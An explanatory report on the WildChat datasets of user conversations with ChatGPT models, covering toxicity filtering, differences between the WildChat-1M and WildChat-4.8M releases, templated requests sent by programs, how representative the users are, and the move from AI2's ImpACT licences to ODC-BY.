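In the draft, Zhao and colleagues planned two editions. Toxic conversations could help researchers study how people misuse chatbots, but publishing them might spread harmful text or make it seem normal. The public edition would leave out every conversation in which OpenAI's Moderation API or Detoxify, a free classifier, had flagged any message. People who wanted the complete edition would have to justify their request with research that promotes AI safety.

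The final paper doesn't describe this split, but the released files follow it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate WildChat's users, starting from a public WildChat-1M file of 837,989 conversations. The WildChat team had made this file by removing the toxic conversations from a fuller one. It has about 202,000 fewer conversations than the total in the WildChat paper, so two studies of "WildChat-1M" may not have used the same data.

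The rule removes many conversations because a single flagged message excludes the whole conversation. The team also set Detoxify to flag anything scoring above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In WildChat-1M, at least one of the two filters flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. The team checked messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic, which supports using both.

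The filtering rule changes the mix of conversations in the public edition. A long conversation has more chances to trigger a filter than a short one, so the rule probably removes long conversations more often. It also removes mostly sexual material, which made up 88.51% of the user messages that the Moderation API flagged. An estimate from the public edition of how often people ask chatbots for erotic stories would therefore be far too low.

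### What the larger release adds

WildChat-4.8M is named for the number of conversations collected, not the number in the public file. Suh and colleagues report that the team removed about 1.54 million toxic conversations, leaving 3,199,860. These figures total about 4.74 million. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, also put the original collection at about 4.8 million, but neither paper explains the difference of roughly 60,000.

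By these figures, the filters removed about a third of the collection, compared with about a fifth of WildChat-1M. Users may have become more likely to ask for toxic material, but repetition could also explain some of the increase, since a flagged request is counted every time it is sent.

The later conversations used newer models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the o1 reasoning models. Suh and colleagues write that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the conversations, but this figure probably describes only the conversations that are new in this release. They also found that 758,979 conversations, or 24% of the public file, appear in WildChat-1M, which contains only conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and older GPT-4 models. The two newer models can therefore account for at most 76% of the whole file.

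Suh and colleagues filtered both releases before using them, and the results show how much of the extra size is repetition:

| Conversations left after each step | WildChat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Public file | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 826,319 | 2,869,082 |
| Conversations also in WildChat-1M removed | – | 2,110,103 |
| English only | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| Formulaic openings removed | 301,396 | 247,830 |

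Last, they dropped any conversation whose first message contained a run of seven words that appeared more than 100 times in the dataset. This removed about 36% of the remaining English conversations from WildChat-1M and 76% of those from WildChat-4.8M. As a result, the larger release added fewer distinctive English conversations than the first had supplied, even though its public file has almost four times as many conversations. The filter is crude and could drop an ordinary question that began with a popular phrase such as "I want you to act as a".

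WildChat-4.8M also doesn't fully replace the smaller WildChat-1M. Not counting duplicates, about 67,000 of the public conversations in WildChat-1M have no exact match in the larger file. The team may have removed some at users' request, reclassified some as toxic, or changed the text of others in a later clean-up. Researchers repeating a study that used WildChat-1M should therefore use that file.

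### Requests sent by programs

Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, count 5.2 million turns and 1.8 million users in the 3.2-million-conversation file. Its conversations average about 1.6 turns, down from 2.54 in WildChat-1M. It has about three times as many conversations as WildChat-1M but almost nine times as many users, counted by address.

Hicke and Tomlinson found a likely reason. After September 2024, the number of conversations surged on some days, and many of them began with the same long text. A program produces this pattern when it pastes new data into a fixed set of instructions and sends the result to a model. The researchers counted a conversation as "templated" if it shared its first 500 characters with at least 99 others. They found 774 templates, and the conversations that used them made up 39% of the public file.

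The most common template, which appeared 200,698 times, gave the model the role of an AI named Zexy in a group chat on Blockman Go, a gaming platform. Other templates were requests to check whether a text was a job advertisement, write about Russian film titles or translate recipe ingredients into French. Nine of the ten most common templates were part of the late surges, and the exception was a request for Midjourney image prompts.

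These requests also weaken the evidence of consent. Anyone using the web page has to click through the terms, but a program may be able to send requests without showing anyone the page. Even if Zexy's operator accepted the terms, the players whose messages it passed on probably never saw them.

Hicke and Tomlinson avoided the surges by using only conversations from before September 2024. They did not remove templates from this earlier period because this made little difference to the trends they were studying. Removing templates from the whole file cut the late surges by more than half but still left an abnormal number of conversations and addresses, perhaps because the 500-character test missed programs whose instructions varied slightly.

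To filter out shared addresses, the researchers dropped any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but about 677,000 conversations, more than a fifth of the file. Some of those addresses may each have belonged to one very active person or program rather than a group. The filter left 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 each, before the researchers applied the September cut-off.

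Zhong and colleagues did not apply such a cut-off. They selected 587,568 conversations in which the model had produced a labelled block of code, and they call every participant a developer. JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, was one of the two most common "languages", at about 20%. Some of these developers may have been automated programs requesting answers in a machine-readable format.

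### Similar to heavy Copilot users

Even without the late surges, WildChat's users do not look like typical chatbot users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with about 12,000 people who used Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They grouped users by the number of days they were active (1–10, 11–25, or 26 or more) and had GPT-4o-mini label the purpose and subject of each conversation.

They then measured how far apart the two groups were in their mixes of purposes and subjects, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance between WildChat and the least active Copilot users was 0.34 for purpose and 0.28 for subject, compared with 0.26 and 0.19 for the most active Copilot users. Among the least active users of each service, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%.

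Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents "power users", probably because of where the team hosted the chatbot. But they compared it with Bing Copilot, which was an unusual choice because Copilot was connected to a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62.4% of Copilot's tasks at the start of the study period, against 32.2% in WildChat's early data. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between a search tool and a general chatbot, rather than the users' skill or commitment. The finding is still a good reason not to treat WildChat as a sample of ordinary AI use.

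### The ImpACT licences

Both the earlier draft and *WildChat* name AI2's ImpACT licences as the terms of release. The name stands for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. AI2 designed the licences for datasets and models. It sets each release's conditions based on a risk assessment, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on WildChat and sells access to it. What it may do depends on the tier:

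| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model for use inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass the dataset on to others | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Sell access to the trained model | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |

None of the tiers requires the company to be non-commercial. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) sets out the full conditions for the low-risk tier. Before releasing the chatbot, the company would have to tell AI2 what it was for, usually through a short form called a Derivative Impact Report, and AI2 could publish the answers. The company would also have to credit AI2, include a copy of the licence and write AI2's use restrictions into its contracts with customers.

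Those restrictions rule out weapons, military surveillance and predicting who will commit a crime, among other uses. They also forbid generating text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, so the chatbot could not pose as a human agent. If the company broke the rules and did not fix the problem within 30 days of being notified, AI2 could end its licence and require it to delete the data. AI2 could also publicly announce any breach of the use restrictions.

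Under AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), the company could use the chatbot only internally. It could not offer the chatbot through a website, because the licence treats online access as distribution.

It is unclear whether all these conditions would apply to a trained model. In its plain-language summary, AI2 counts a model trained on its data as a "derivative". The legal text covers only modified data and works that US copyright law would treat as derived from the data, and whether a model is such a work is a difficult legal question. The company could argue that it owed AI2 no impact report, though it still could not use the data to train a model for a banned purpose. AI2 tells readers of the summary to rely on the legal text, but following the broader definition would be safer.

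The WildChat papers do not name the dataset's tier. *WildBench* (2024), the paper on the benchmark made from reserved WildChat conversations, names the low-risk licence for the benchmark's data. But the benchmark is a small selection of tasks, and AI2 could reasonably have judged a million conversations, many of them toxic, to be riskier. AI2 might also have put the public and complete editions of WildChat in different tiers.

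### The change to ODC-BY

Hicke and Tomlinson give a different licence for WildChat-4.8M, ODC-BY, which is a standard licence from Open Data Commons. It lets anyone use, copy, change and share a dataset if they credit the source. The company in the example could sell its chatbot with a notice that it had used WildChat. It could also share the dataset, and it would not need to report to AI2 or pass on any use restrictions.

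None of these papers gives the date of WildChat's licence change or the reason for it. *WildFeedback* (2024), which describes a method for learning from users' reactions to a chatbot, lists ODC-BY as the licence for the million-conversation dataset as well, which shows that the change also applied to the older data. It doesn't show when the change happened, because the paper first appeared in August 2024 but a conference published it in 2026, and its authors could have added or updated the licence in between.

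AI2 did explain a similar licence change for Dolma, the collection of text it used to train its OLMo language models. In its April 15 post *Making a switch* (2024), the institute wrote that researchers had found unexpected uses for Dolma and needed a more flexible licence. People who already had the data could use it under the new terms without downloading it again. The WildChat team may have had similar reasons, but the post does not mention WildChat. In May 2024, *WildChat* still named the ImpACT licences, so AI2 either did not change all its datasets at once or left an old sentence in the paper.

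ODC-BY makes WildChat easier to use, especially for researchers who combine many datasets and would otherwise have to track separate conditions for each. But AI2 gives up its use restrictions and a way of finding out what people build. It is uncertain how much protection this removes, because AI2 said the impact reports relied on users' honesty. The ImpACT restrictions also did not specifically forbid trying to identify the people in a dataset, one of the main risks to WildChat's users.

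### Permissions that AI2 cannot give

A dataset licence covers only the rights that the licensor holds. Even under ODC-BY, a company has to consider three other sets of rights and obligations.

Users' agreement with the WildChat team is separate from the licence, and it did not tell them which licence would apply or what strangers could do with the data. Neither the ImpACT terms nor ODC-BY, as AI2 describes it, requires people to delete their copies of a chat when its author withdraws. Privacy law may require a company to protect personal details in the data, whatever the licence permits.

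Other people may own some of the text. If a user pasted in a newspaper article and asked for a summary, the newspaper probably held the copyright, and the user could not transfer it to AI2 by clicking "I Agree". The low-risk ImpACT licence put this risk on anyone who used the data. AI2 did not guarantee that the data was free of other people's rights, and a company whose use of the data led to a claim would have to defend AI2 as well as itself.

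OpenAI's models wrote the replies in each conversation, and OpenAI sets its own terms for using them, including limits on developing competing models. AI2 can't waive these terms by choosing a permissive licence. *WildChat* does not discuss them, although the team trained its own chatbot, WildLlama, on the data. A company that only downloaded WildChat might argue that it never agreed to OpenAI's terms, but this would be harder to argue if the company also had an OpenAI account.
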